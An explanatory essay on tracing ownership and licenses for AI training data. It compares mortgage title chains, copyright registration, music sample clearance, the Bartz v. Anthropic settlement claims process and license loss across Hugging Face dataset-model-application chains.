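In *U.S. Bank Nat. Ass'n v. Ibanez* (Gants, 2011), a court asked for the documents behind one such claim. MERS does not appear in the chain of transfers, so the case shows that lenders could lose track of a mortgage without it. Antonio Ibanez borrowed $103,500 in December 2005 to buy a house in Springfield, Massachusetts. The lender, Rose Mortgage, signed a transfer that left the recipient's name blank. Somebody later stamped in the name of Option One, another mortgage company, and the county recorded the transfer. U.S. Bank said the mortgage had then passed through two Lehman Brothers companies and a third firm before reaching a trust it managed, which also held about 1,220 other loans.

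U.S. Bank foreclosed in July 2007 and bought the house itself for $94,350. It later asked a court to confirm that it owned the house. The judge gave it time to find proof that it had held the mortgage when it foreclosed, and the two banks in the combined case produced hundreds of pages. For the Ibanez mortgage, three things were missing:

- The trust agreement that supposedly transferred the mortgage. U.S. Bank supplied a 273-page description for investors, which said only that mortgages "will be" transferred.
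- The schedule to that agreement, which should have listed the Ibanez loan.
- Any evidence that the company transferring the mortgage to the trust had ever held it. The last recorded holder was still Option One.

Option One's successor signed a transfer to U.S. Bank only in September 2008, more than a year after the sale. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that this was too late. U.S. Bank had not shown that it had the power to foreclose in July 2007, so it had not shown that it owned the house.

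The court allowed a lender to prove its claim with either a complete chain of transfers or a single transfer from the recorded holder, and did not require the lender to record them before foreclosing. A signed agreement covering a whole pool of mortgages might also be enough if its schedule clearly identified the loan. No one disputed that Ibanez had defaulted. In a separate opinion, Justice Cordy criticized the banks' "utter carelessness" in documenting what they owned.

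A dataset license can fail in the same way. If a company buys training rights to "the recordings listed in Exhibit A" and nobody can find Exhibit A, the contract does not show that any particular recording was included, even if the contract is genuine and the seller honest. Even with the exhibit, the seller might, like Lovo, have had no such rights to pass on. A release signed after an advertisement has aired may settle a dispute with the actor, but it should carry its real date, because it does not show that the agency had permission when the advertisement aired.

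### What the US copyright record can prove

Copyright does not depend on registration, but Congress offers incentives to register. *Benefits of Registration* (2024) lists access to federal courts for infringement suits, possible statutory damages and attorney's fees for those who register in time, and the use of the registration as prima facie evidence, which a court accepts unless the other side rebuts it. Registration also determined which books could appear on the works list in the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement.

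The U.S. Copyright Office does not ordinarily investigate the facts behind that presumption, according to its *Examination Practices* (2021). It examines whether the work is a kind that copyright can protect and whether the application is consistent, but it generally accepts the facts an applicant states, and does not generally search for earlier registrations or compare the work with others. A stranger who falsely claimed to have taken the street-market photograph could probably register it, so long as nothing in the application or the Office's own records contradicted the claim. Knowingly making a false statement of a material fact is a crime, which presumably deters some people, but the real photographer might not learn of the registration until a dispute arose.

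Recording a transfer is a separate step and is also voluntary. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Recordation of Transfers and Other Documents* explains that the Office keeps and indexes a copy of the document but does not decide whether it is legally effective. In this respect the Office resembles a county deeds office. If the document clearly identifies a registered work, the law treats everyone as knowing what the document says, which is called constructive notice. The filing procedures in the circular, which the Office has since replaced, generally required a document to be accompanied by any schedule it mentioned. The papers U.S. Bank gave the court would not have met that requirement.

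Patry (2005), in *Recordation of Documents*, compares the copyright rules for competing buyers to a race-notice land law. One important difference is the grace period in the copyright statute (OpenJurist, *17 USC 205*). Suppose the photographer has registered the market picture, sells the copyright to one agency on 1 March, and sells it again on 10 March to a second agency that doesn't know about the first sale. The second agency searches the record, finds nothing, and records its purchase on 12 March. The first agency still wins if it records on 28 March, because a buyer has one month from signing to record (two if the signing was abroad), but it loses if it waits until 5 April. So a clean search on the day of purchase is not conclusive. Legislative notes in Justia's *2011 US Code* (2011) mention the objection that any grace period stops buyers from relying on the record at a given moment,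 but describe the arrangement as a reasonable compromise.

The notes describe a second gap that matters more for AI. A nonexclusive license in a signed document is valid against a later buyer of the copyright even if nobody recorded it. The photographer could license the picture to an AI company for training and then sell the copyright to an agency, which would be bound by a license it could not have found. So a search that finds no training license does not show that the developer lacks one.

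Copyright records often cannot establish even outright ownership. BTLJ's summary notes that no comprehensive list of copyrights exists, and that an employer, an heir or a later buyer may own a work instead of its author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report FY 2025* counts 415,780 registrations that year, and 12,310 recorded documents covering about 5.7 million works. Only 79,712 of the registrations were for visual arts, according to the Office's *Facts at a Glance*. Some of these cover groups of photographs, but they can hardly include more than a small share of the pictures people post online. About 28% of the pre-1978 record books were not yet online. The catalog indexes works by names, titles and registration numbers, and a developer who has only an image file may have none of these.

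### What likeness rights lack

The United States lacks even an incomplete record like this for a living person's face or voice. An actor cannot register a voice with a national office, get an identifying number for it, or obtain a certificate that a court will presume correct. If an actor sells exclusive use of a voice clone in car advertisements to two companies, no federal filing rule determines which company's claim prevails. California does keep a register for the heirs of dead celebrities, who cannot recover damages under its statute for uses that occur before they file. Consent registries such as the Human Consent Registry record what people will allow, not who owns a right.

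While a person is alive, though, it is usually clear whose likeness it is, whereas the copyright in a photograph may have passed from the photographer to an employer or an heir without any public record. A checker who can reach Paul Lehrman does not need a register to find out whether he agreed to a clone of his voice. A register would mainly help people checking hundreds of voices, or a voice they do not recognize.

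### What a reliable registry needs

A land title has a number that refers to a particular area on a map. A similar number would have to connect a voice or photograph with every license for it. Names would not be enough, because the voice Lovo called "Kyle Snow" was Lehrman's, and many photographs have no title. The number would also have to stay with every copy of the file, since a developer who never sees the number can't use it.

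Entries need some legal effect, or people will stop making them, as lenders did in the counties. But full Torrens effect would be a mistake for likenesses. Money can partly replace Ana's house, but an actor whose forged release reached the register would have to put up with a clone the actor never agreed to, perhaps selling something the actor dislikes. It would be safer to treat an entry as evidence that the actor can rebut, and to let filing dates settle disputes only between companies with genuine licenses. AcaWiki's *Land Recording and Copyright Reform* describes a softer penalty for failing to record a copyright transfer properly. The buyer would keep a nonexclusive license, which is possible because two people can use the same work at once. This penalty would suit stock photographs better than voices in advertising, where a company often pays to keep a voice away from its competitors.

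Users should be expected to search a register only if the search would find what they need, so constructive notice in copyright depends on the work being clearly identified and registered. A duty to search the register should not replace other easy checks. In 2015 the lender Swift won compensation from HM Land Registry for a forged mortgage, even though, as the registry complained, asking the person living in the house would have exposed the fraud. A company licensing a voice should likewise have to ask the actor as well as search the register.

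Mistakes will get in anyway, so the register needs a way to remove them. When somebody applies to correct a title in England and Wales, HM Land Registry normally notifies the people affected and gives them until noon on the fifteenth working day to respond. If they object and cannot reach an agreement, a tribunal decides. HM Land Registry also offers owners free alerts as soon as anyone applies to change their entry, and more than 900,000 accounts were active by March 2026. Alerts would probably be the most useful feature to copy for likenesses. If a registry notified actors whenever someone filed a release in their name, many forgeries would fail before anyone made a clone.

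A land registry's compensation for errors is harder to copy. HM Land Registry can guarantee titles for nine pence each partly because it examines applications carefully, and its running costs in 2025–26 came to about £18 per title. That is trivial for a house but probably more than most photographs in a scraped dataset would ever earn. A registry that skipped the examination would spend less but face more claims. If one entry in a hundred led to a £20,000 payment, each entry would have to bring in £200 to cover the claims alone. A guarantee may therefore be affordable for commercial voice licenses well before it is for ordinary photographs.

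## Finding every owner in music clearance and the Anthropic book settlement

Music companies license works that earn very little per use, and they have no register with the authority of a land title. Over several decades they have developed other ways to find and pay owners. In 2025 and 2026 the book trade had to attempt something similar quickly, when a settlement with the AI company Anthropic required lawyers to find the owners of nearly half a million books.

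### Why one sample needs several permissions

A sample is a piece of an existing recording that a musician reuses in a new one. It usually involves two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and lyrics, and typically belongs to the songwriters or their music publishers. The other covers the recorded performance and typically belongs to a record label. A band that records its own version of a released song needs rights only to the composition, and US law lets it record the song without the owner's agreement if it pays a set rate. The law has no such provision for samples, so the owner of either copyright can refuse or set any price.

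Suppose a producer wants to sample four bars from a 1978 soul record. A label owns the recording. Three people wrote the song, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each has a different publisher, so the producer has to deal with four companies. US law allows one co-owner to grant a nonexclusive license to the whole composition if it shares the proceeds with the others. But publishers usually license only their own shares, and in some countries, including the UK, every co-owner has to agree. A producer who wants to sell the new record widely therefore needs permission from all four companies.

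This gives each of them a veto. If each company has a 90% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, all four agree only about 66% of the time. The publisher with the 20% share can hold out for far more than a fifth of the fee, because the other three permissions are useless without its own. The deal can also be blocked because nobody can find an heir whose permission is required.

More permissions may also be needed when one sample contains another. If the producer samples a 1994 hip-hop track that sampled the soul record, the owners of both recordings may have to agree. A license from the 1994 label doesn't cover the soul record unless that label had acquired the right to license it to others. The lack of such a right also affected Lovo's subscribers.

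### When courts began to require clearance

Hip-hop producers in the 1980s often used samples without asking permission. That became much riskier after *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991), in which the rapper Biz Markie had sampled Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". Judge Kevin Duffy stopped sales of the record and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. The main dispute was over who owned the song, which Duffy decided using the copyright documents, the deeds transferring the rights, and O'Sullivan's testimony. He also counted it against the defendants that they had written to ask for permission and then released the record without getting it.

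The Sixth Circuit went further in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005). The rap group N.W.A had taken a two-second guitar figure from a Funkadelic record, lowered its pitch and looped it. The judges told musicians to "Get a license or do not sample," holding that copying any part of a recording requires a license, even if nobody would recognize the result.

In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the Ninth Circuit openly disagreed with the Sixth. The case concerned a 0.23-second horn sound in Madonna's "Vogue", which her producer had allegedly taken from an earlier record. The majority held that copying too slight for an ordinary listener to notice does not infringe copyright in a recording. The same sample could therefore need a license in Tennessee, which is in the Sixth Circuit, but not in California, which is in the Ninth. A label that sells in both states will probably clear it anyway.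 If it doesn't, its file should record why, so that a later buyer does not assume the license was lost.

### Clearance houses and pre-cleared catalogs

For a fee, a clearance house identifies the owners, sends each of them the sample and the new track, negotiates prices and collects the signed licenses. It normally has no rights of its own to grant. If it overlooks a songwriter, the producer can have a set of genuine licenses that looks complete and still lack permission.

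Companies that run pre-cleared catalogs negotiate with rights owners in advance. Tracklib, for example, makes agreements covering both the recording and the composition, then lets producers license samples on posted terms. This removes the risk of a late veto, but mostly by leaving out records whose owners would not all sign. Splice sells sounds that musicians made for reuse, which avoids most of the old ownership questions, although a contributor could still upload someone else's work. A voice-cloning service with a menu of ready-made voices works much like a pre-cleared catalog.

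### Unmatched royalties and false claims

Unlike with sampling, the law allows a streaming service to use a composition before anyone has found its owners. Since January 2021 a nonprofit called the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) has run a blanket license for US streaming and download services. The services pay the MLC and report which recordings people played. The MLC then links each recording to a composition, and the composition to the owners registered in its database.

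An unmatched work is one in use whose owner nobody has identified in the available records. In February 2021, the services transferred to the MLC about $424 million in unmatched royalties from before the blanket license began. Works can go unmatched because a recording and its composition have different identifying numbers, and no complete table connects the two. Songwriters also misspell titles, register late or register only part of a song. Sometimes the registered shares add up to more than 100%, and the MLC holds the disputed money until the claimants resolve the dispute.

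The MLC must hold unclaimed royalties for at least three years. After that, the law allows it to distribute them to known copyright owners according to market share. A large publisher could therefore receive money earned by songs it has never owned, which gives it little financial reason to help identify the real owners.

YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with reference files supplied by rightsholders. When a video matches, the rightsholder can block it or collect its advertising revenue. A match shows that two pieces of audio are the same, but not that whoever supplied the reference file owns the music. YouTube counted more than 2.2 billion Content ID claims in 2024, and uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them.

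Two men in Arizona, Jose Teran and Webster Batista, took advantage of this through a company called MediaMuv. They looked for songs on YouTube, many by Latin musicians, from which nobody was collecting revenue. They then told AdRev, a company that managed Content ID claims for smaller rightsholders, that they owned more than 50,000 of these songs, and collected about $23 million over roughly four years. Both pleaded guilty, and in 2023 courts sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46. The songs were attractive because their real owners had not claimed them, so a rival claim was unlikely. An unmatched work is therefore more exposed to fraud than a famous one, and a registry should look harder at the first claim to a work that has gone unclaimed for years.

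### Whether AI music licenses include the artist's consent

In 2024 the major labels sued two AI music companies, Suno and Udio, for allegedly training on their recordings without permission. Some of these disputes ended in licenses. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with both companies the following month. In January 2026 Udio also reached an agreement with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels.

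Whether each artist has consented depends on the use. A label that owns a recording can often license it for training without asking the performer, although some artists' contracts may require approval. But the labels have promised artists a choice about the use of their voices. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff in October 2025 that the company would not license a model that used an artist's voice without consent. Warner said its artists and songwriters would control whether new AI-generated music used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. That list doesn't include recordings used for training, so Warner could apparently keep its promise while licensing an artist's whole catalog to train a model, as long as it asked the artist before letting anyone imitate them.

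Merlin's members can decide whether to take part, but they are labels and distributors, and a singer may not agree with the label's decision. Irving Azoff, the manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, warned after Universal's settlement that artists could end up with scraps. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how far he was right.

Split ownership limits these deals as well. Warner may own a recording of a song that belongs partly to a rival's publishing company, and Warner can't give permission on the rival's behalf. A major label's license doesn't by itself show which catalogs trained a model or whether a particular artist opted in, so a business that buys a track from a licensed AI service should find out which catalogs were used and ask for the opt-in record of any artist whose voice the track imitates.

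### What *Bartz v. Anthropic* decided

Anthropic had no licenses to trace for the books at issue in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors filed in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) summarizes Judge William Alsup's June 2025 fair use ruling. He found that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. Downloading millions of books from pirate libraries to build a permanent collection was not fair use, at least on the evidence at that stage.

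Alsup then certified a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. The class covered two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), but not Books3, a smaller collection that Anthropic had also downloaded. The class action concerned only the piracy, so the fair-use ruling on training applies only to the three named authors, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* by the Authors Guild, a writers' organization.

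The two sides settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. At trial, the authors could have won from $200 to $150,000 for each book, or nothing. Alsup retired from the case, and his successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval in July 2026.

The settlement payment did not give Anthropic a license to the books, so a dataset index that listed them as "licensed" because of it would be wrong. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), class members gave up claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their books up to 25 August 2025, but kept any claims about what its models produce and about its later conduct. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. It has stated that neither library was in the training data of any language model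 it has released commercially.

### From seven million files to 482,460 books

Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files. The Authors Guild reports that around 500,000 titles were expected to qualify after duplicates and ineligible works were removed. Because the larger figure counts copies, the two numbers can't be used to calculate the share of pirated books that qualified. Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams, reports in *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) that most of the excluded works were foreign or had no US copyright registration.

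To qualify, a book had to meet three conditions:

- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers that publishers and Amazon use.
- Somebody had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
- The registration came before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of first publication.

The five-year limit determines whether the certificate counts as evidence of ownership. The other deadline determines whether an owner can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of a loss. Alsup limited the class to books that met both deadlines, which avoided a separate argument about evidence and damages for every title.

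The Authors Guild gives 10 August 2022 as the download date for these purposes. A novel published in March 2020 and registered a year later would meet both registration rules. One published in March 2022 and registered that October would not, because it was registered after the download and more than three months after publication. A book published in 2005 and registered in 2015 would also fail, even though it was registered seven years before the download.

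Applying these rules meant matching pirated files to booksellers' numbers and government records, which were not designed to be used together. In Class Counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), the authors' lawyers describe thousands of hours spent matching data from several sources. The Authors Guild's advice to writers searching for their own registrations shows why this takes so long: the catalog may contain a misspelled name, a pen name or a working title.

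The final list had 482,460 works. Class counsel argue that it is fairly complete because the settlement price covered up to 500,000 works, so Anthropic could have added about 17,500 more at no cost and ended those claims too, but did not. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic knew of no large group of missing books, but weaker evidence that none existed, since Anthropic may not have searched very hard. Some authors objected that the list mishandled group registrations, which cover several works at once. Martínez-Olguín overruled them, partly because owners of unlisted books keep their claims. Those owners get no payment from the settlement, however, and would have to bring their own lawsuits.

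For the purposes of the settlement, the parties then formally agreed that every work on the list met all the criteria concerning the work itself, including those on publication, registration and downloading by Anthropic. This made the rest of the process much easier, because claimants had to prove only that they owned the relevant rights. Authors did not have to show that a particular file on Anthropic's servers contained their book, which few could have done.

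The stipulation is limited as evidence because it binds only the parties to this settlement, who had good reasons to accept a few errors in exchange for finality. Someone suing another AI company over the same book would have to prove the download again. Of the six links needed for a licensed item, the parties agreed on the identity of the work and its actual use, and had only authority left to verify. Few dataset buyers will have an opponent willing to agree on those two links.

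### Books that publishers failed to register

Many publishing contracts make the publisher responsible for registration. If a publisher forgot, the book stayed off the list and the author received nothing for it. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author whose publisher had registered only two of the five books it published for them. The author expected to lose about $4,500 in total, their half of the award for each of the other three books, while the publisher collected its half for the two registered ones.

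An author who lost an award because the publisher failed to register the book's copyright may have a claim for breach of contract, according to the Authors Guild. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for awards lost this way, and the Guild hopes other publishers will do the same. Without such an offer, an author has to know what the contract says, find a copy of it and be willing to confront a publisher that may still be selling the author's other books. Registration doesn't determine who wrote a book or whether Anthropic copied it, so a checker who treats registries as complete would also overlook these authors.

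### Who claimed the books

The settlement administrator, JND Legal Administration, had to find the owners before they could file claims. It collected contact details from the Copyright Office, the company that issues American ISBNs, authors' groups, Amazon and more than 170 publishers. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reports that notices reached people connected with 99.5% of the listed works. Owners of 1,802 works, about 0.37% of the list, opted out by the deadline. Judge Martínez-Olguín allowed two more people, Laura Esquivel and Jordi Castells, to opt out after it.

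By 19 March 2026, less than two weeks before the deadline, claimants had filed for 264,809 works. By mid-April the number was 440,490, which suggests that large publishers filed in bulk near the deadline. Class Counsel's September *Status Report* (2026) gives a final figure of 449,731, or 93.2% of the list, although the court could still accept some late claims. The Authors Guild puts the usual claim rate for class actions at around 10%.

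The 93.2% figure is impressive, but a book counted once it had one valid claim, so the administrator may not have found every owner. Claimants were asked to name any other owners, who could then receive a share without filing. An owner who could not be reached or did not answer forfeited their share. The administrator probably found at least one owner of a book more often than all of them, and clearing a sample requires finding all of them.

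Unclaimed books also raised the payments to other owners, as unclaimed songs do at the MLC. The settlement administrator divides the available money by the number of claimed works. If somebody had claimed every listed book whose owners stayed in the settlement, the first installment would have been about $2,062 a book instead of $2,204.

### Dividing the award between authors and publishers

A book usually has more than one claimant. When an author gives a publisher exclusive rights in return for royalties, copyright law treats the publisher as the legal owner of those rights and the author as a beneficial owner, someone entitled to income from them. Both belonged to the class. If the contract has ended and the rights have reverted to the author, the author is the legal owner again.

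For trade and university press books, the default on the claim form was an even split between author and publisher, because most such contracts divide the proceeds of infringement cases that way. Two co-authors would share the authors' half, so each would get about $750 of a $3,000 award. Claimants could ask for a different split and support it with a contract. If the author and publisher both chose the default, neither had to produce the contract. This made claims much faster, but for many books nobody checked the contract that determines who owns what.

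The settlement set no default split for educational books because their contracts vary too much. Each claimant had to state in good faith what share the contract gave them. Self-published authors, and authors whose rights had reverted, could claim the full award.

An author's share of the settlement can depend on when the rights reverted. The Authors Guild's position is that an author whose rights reverted before 10 August 2022 should normally receive the full payment. If they reverted later, the publisher may still be entitled to half, because it owned the rights when Anthropic copied the book. An author can therefore have a valid reversion letter and own all the rights today, but be owed only half. The court in *Ibanez* also looked at who held the mortgage on the relevant date, and a later document did not change the result.

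### Conflicting claims

In early September 2026 the administrator began sending claimants a summary of who else had claimed each book and what share they wanted. Authors soon reported many errors, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) collected many of these reports. Some publishers had claimed half or all of the award for books whose rights had reverted, including 16 books by one author. Others had claimed 100% of the award for books still in print.

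Most of these mistakes were probably honest. Kensington's chief executive blamed a misunderstanding about the bulk-claim form, and HarperCollins corrected claims on reverted books after authors complained. The Authors Guild reported that some publishers told the administrator they had selected 100% by accident. When a publisher files for thousands of titles in one spreadsheet, a single wrong entry can produce thousands of false claims. These errors were discovered quickly because most authors had filed for the same books, but a 100% entry would have produced no conflict for a book that only the publisher had claimed.

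Literary agencies also appeared as claimants, although agents do not own the books they sell. Several agencies said they had never filed anything. One agent suggested that publishers had copied the agency's name from the contract clause about where to send payments, which does not establish who owns the rights. Similar confusion seems likely in any license database that fills in its owner field from payment records.

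A few cases looked worse. One author found that a stranger, apparently a scammer, had claimed the entire award for several titles. A company unknown to the authors claimed books from a defunct publisher, which could be fraud or a legitimate purchase of the publisher's assets. A finance company also began offering authors up to $1,500 a book for their claims, which would add another transfer to the chain.

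Educational publishers caused a more substantive dispute. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026) summarizes an October letter in which the association alleged that some publishers were claiming 85% to 95% of the award. The association also said that many authors no longer had their contracts and could not afford lawyers. The court had not ruled on these complaints. Such high shares may be correct under some textbook contracts, but much depends on how a book is classified. A *For Dummies* author, commenting at Writer Beware, said that Wiley had classed the series as educational and claimed 90%, even though ordinary bookstores sell it.

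The portal's labels were unreliable. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained that seven of her books were still marked as in disagreement after she and her publisher had agreed on the split. Writer Beware reported that staff had to review every correction by hand, so authors kept seeing old errors and resubmitting the same changes. It also described a page headed "No Disagreements" that contained claims its writer disputed. Percentages that add up to 100 show only that the entries are compatible.

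Nobody has published a total for works with conflicting claims. Class counsel's September report doesn't include one, and neither did the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website in late November. Writer Beware guessed that the problem was big but acknowledged seeing only a small part of it.

One publisher's accounts give a very rough indication of the extent of disputes. The list included 14,087 Bloomsbury titles, and half of the first installment on all of them would be about $15.5 million. EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) puts the company's first payment at the equivalent of $9.3 million, about 60% of that. Disputes may account for some of the difference, but so may reverted rights, unclaimed books and different contractual shares. The 40% shortfall therefore can't be taken as the share of Bloomsbury's titles in dispute, still less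 as the share for the whole list.

### The special master and the November payments

Claimants who disagreed were supposed to negotiate first, with the administrator's help. They originally had 30 days, which became 60 after the September errors. If they still can't agree, the dispute goes to Theodore Cheng, the special master, a neutral decision-maker whom the court appointed. Nobody can appeal his decisions. This should prevent a dispute over $1,500 from lasting for years, but an author who has lost the contract gets only one chance to persuade him.

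On 13 November the administrator told claimants which works were due for payment and gave them until 20 November to object. It planned to pay for the undisputed works in the week of 23 November and leave the rest for later rounds. The Authors Guild expected payment in December where the only problem was a clerical error or a disagreement between publishers.

The first installment was based on the money Anthropic had paid so far, with interest. Class counsel expected about $1,083.0 million in the account, from which they subtracted $71.1 million in legal fees and $20.9 million for expenses, awards to the named plaintiffs and a reserve:

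($1,083.0 million − $71.1 million − $20.9 million) / 449,731 ≈ $2,204 per work.

Anthropic still owed $450 million plus interest. After the remaining legal fees, that should add about $930 a work, bringing the total to a little over $3,100. The payment was due within 30 days of Anthropic's stock market listing, which the Authors Guild dates to mid-November.

Finding the owners cost little in comparison. The administrator estimated its expenses at about $15 million, or $31 per listed work, excluding the lawyers' and experts' time. That is about 1% of a $3,000 award. At the same rate, checking the million-image dataset that contains the street-market photograph would cost $31 million, and photographs usually have neither an ISBN nor a publisher that can supply the owner's address.

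Other buyers can't easily reuse the results. The public can search the list of works, but claimants need a number and PIN to see who claimed a book, and the contracts and other papers sent to Cheng remain under seal. Confidentiality protects authors' private terms and probably made them more willing to share their contracts, but an AI company that wants to license one of these 449,731 books next year will have to find its owners again.

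## Tracing a dataset's license back to its sources

AI developers rarely deal with owners one at a time, as a music producer does. They usually download a ready-made dataset, or a model that somebody else has trained, from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing both. An item's page there may have a license tag, which the uploader chose. Checking the tag means working backwards through everything the uploader used:

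1. Identify the exact version of the dataset, because datasets change and different copies circulate under one name.
2. List its sources, such as older datasets, websites and AI models that generated some of the text. Then list the sources of those sources.
3. Find the license that each source's owner actually granted, preferably on the owner's own site.
4. Compare those terms with one another and with the license on the finished item.
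5. Record whatever is still unknown. A missing license does not make something free to use, since copyright reserves all rights by default.

### A model with 21 declared datasets

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, which lets software find sentences with similar meanings. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found 1,656 applications that use it on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model is tagged Apache-2.0, a license that allows almost any use, including commercial use, if people who pass the work on keep the license text and notices. But nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared license, and another three have share-alike terms, which require anyone who distributes an adaptation to use the same license.

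Even identifying which version of a dataset was used can be difficult. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page gives only the names of the model's training datasets, including "ms_marco", Microsoft's collection of Bing questions with passages that answer them. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ms_marco"* describes two versions, with 82,326 and 808,731 training examples. The model's developers report using 9,144,553 examples from MS MARCO, which matches neither version. They probably used a related collection that Microsoft made for testing search engines, but the name alone doesn't confirm this.

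The list of sources is also incomplete. The model card, a description written by the developers, has a fuller table of training data, which survives in a copy on Hugging Face. The largest entry is Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018, which make up 726,484,430 of the 1,170,060,424 training examples (62%). The 21 declared datasets don't include these comments or two smaller entries, COCO image captions and SQuAD2.0. Someone who checked only the tags would therefore miss most of the training examples listed in the table.

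Even the table doesn't show what the model learned from. The developers trained it for 100,000 steps on 1,024 examples at a time, so they used at most about 102 million examples, less than 9% of the total. They sampled some datasets more heavily than others, so Reddit's share of the training may have been well above or below 62%. They had also started from an existing model, whose training data would need a separate search.

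Finding the actual licenses takes longer than reading tags. MS MARCO's card had no license tag in 2024, and its licensing section read "More Information Needed", so it is probably one of the nine. But on its *MS MARCO* page, Microsoft limits the dataset to non-commercial research, says it is not extending any license, and warns that "we may not own the underlying rights in the documents". Someone who recorded only "no license found" would have missed the non-commercial restriction, which matters a great deal to a business.

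The license for Natural Questions, a Google dataset of search questions, is easier to trace. Its Hugging Face card lists a Creative Commons share-alike license, and Google confirms this on its site.

Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, has conflicting license labels. On Hugging Face, one *flickr30k* page has the license tag "other", and a second copy has no license tag. On its page *flickr30k image caption dataset*, the data vendor Innovatiana lists it as CC0, a waiver of copyright, and says commercial use is allowed. None of these labels comes with evidence from the people who took the pictures, so choosing the most convenient one would be a mistake. MiniLM's developers used only the captions, but someone training an image model on the photographs would face the same questions as the developer with the street-market picture.

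After the comparison, part of the record might look like this:

| Source | Training examples listed | Terms found | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100,231 | Share-alike, confirmed by Google | Differs from Apache-2.0; effect on the model disputed |
| MS MARCO | 9,144,553 | Non-commercial research only | Conflicts with commercial use; version and document owners unknown |
| Flickr30k captions | 317,695 | Three copies with different labels | License unknown |
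| Reddit comments | 726,484,430 | Not among the declared datasets | Undeclared source; permission unknown |

An accurate entry for the model would be "developers offer it under Apache-2.0; rights in the training data not verified". SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing a product's components, can already hold this kind of record for AI models, but according to Jewitt, Li and colleagues, no tool fills in such records automatically.

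### How often terms disappear

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre, did much of this tracing by hand. Its 2024 audit covered more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the license over 70% of the time, and that more than half of the licenses they did give had errors. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the initiative used the term "license laundering" for datasets that appeared on these sites with more permissive labels than their creators intended.

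*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed the labels further, tracing popular datasets and models into nearly 140,000 software repositories. The July 2026 study by Jewitt and colleagues uses "license laundering" more broadly, to mean the loss or replacement of license terms as a dataset passes into models and applications.

The July study examined chains of one dataset, one model trained on it and one application that uses the model. The researchers linked datasets to models using the datasets declared for each model on Hugging Face. To link models to applications, they searched GitHub and analyzed the code to confirm that each application loaded the model. They sorted the license labels into types, such as permissive, share-alike and unknown. After they removed chains with labels they couldn't classify, 232,270 remained.

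In 144,631 of these chains (62.3%), at least one item had no declared license. Checking only the model's license would often miss this gap, because the model had a declared license in 88.8% of the chains where its training dataset had none. For example, 208 of the 243 models trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labeled photographs, had a declared license, although the dataset itself did not.

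In the other 87,639 chains, every item had a declared license, but 32,901 chains (37.5%) lost at least one type of term along the way. The dataset had share-alike terms in 15,678 chains, and the application also had them in only 739 of those (4.7%). Some of the 739 may be coincidences, because an application's developer can pick a share-alike license without knowing what the dataset required.

Permissive licenses survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of chains, while each type of license with substantial restrictions survived in less than 7%. The difference is less striking than it looks because many developers would choose permissive licenses anyway, so these licenses would survive most chains even if nobody looked at the dataset.

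The stage at which license terms were lost depended on the type of license. Copyleft licenses, which require a whole derived work to carry the same terms, passed from dataset to model only 0.9% of the time. Licenses written for AI models, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, passed from dataset to model 55.8% of the time, but from model to application only 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and had a declared license, 314 declared a different type of license from StarCoder's. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot satisfy a license's terms either choose a permissive label or leave the license out.

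### A few datasets account for most of the problem

Among datasets with no declared license, the top 10% accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a license its dataset lacked. ImageNet-1K reached 1,709 applications, The Pile (a large text collection) 2,139, and BookCorpus 1,695. A checker with limited time should start with the most widely used datasets and publish the results so others need not repeat the work. But the research may only confirm that the answer is unknown. ImageNet's photographs have many owners, so no single person could license them all.

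Concentration also affects how to read the percentages. If every combination of dataset, model and application counts as a chain, MiniLM alone could supply

21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains,

or about 15% of the sample. Its three share-alike datasets could account for up to 4,968 of the 15,678 share-alike chains, nearly a third, although applications with no declared license would drop out of that count. So 62.3% describes the paths by which popular material reaches software. The share of datasets with no declared license could be quite different.

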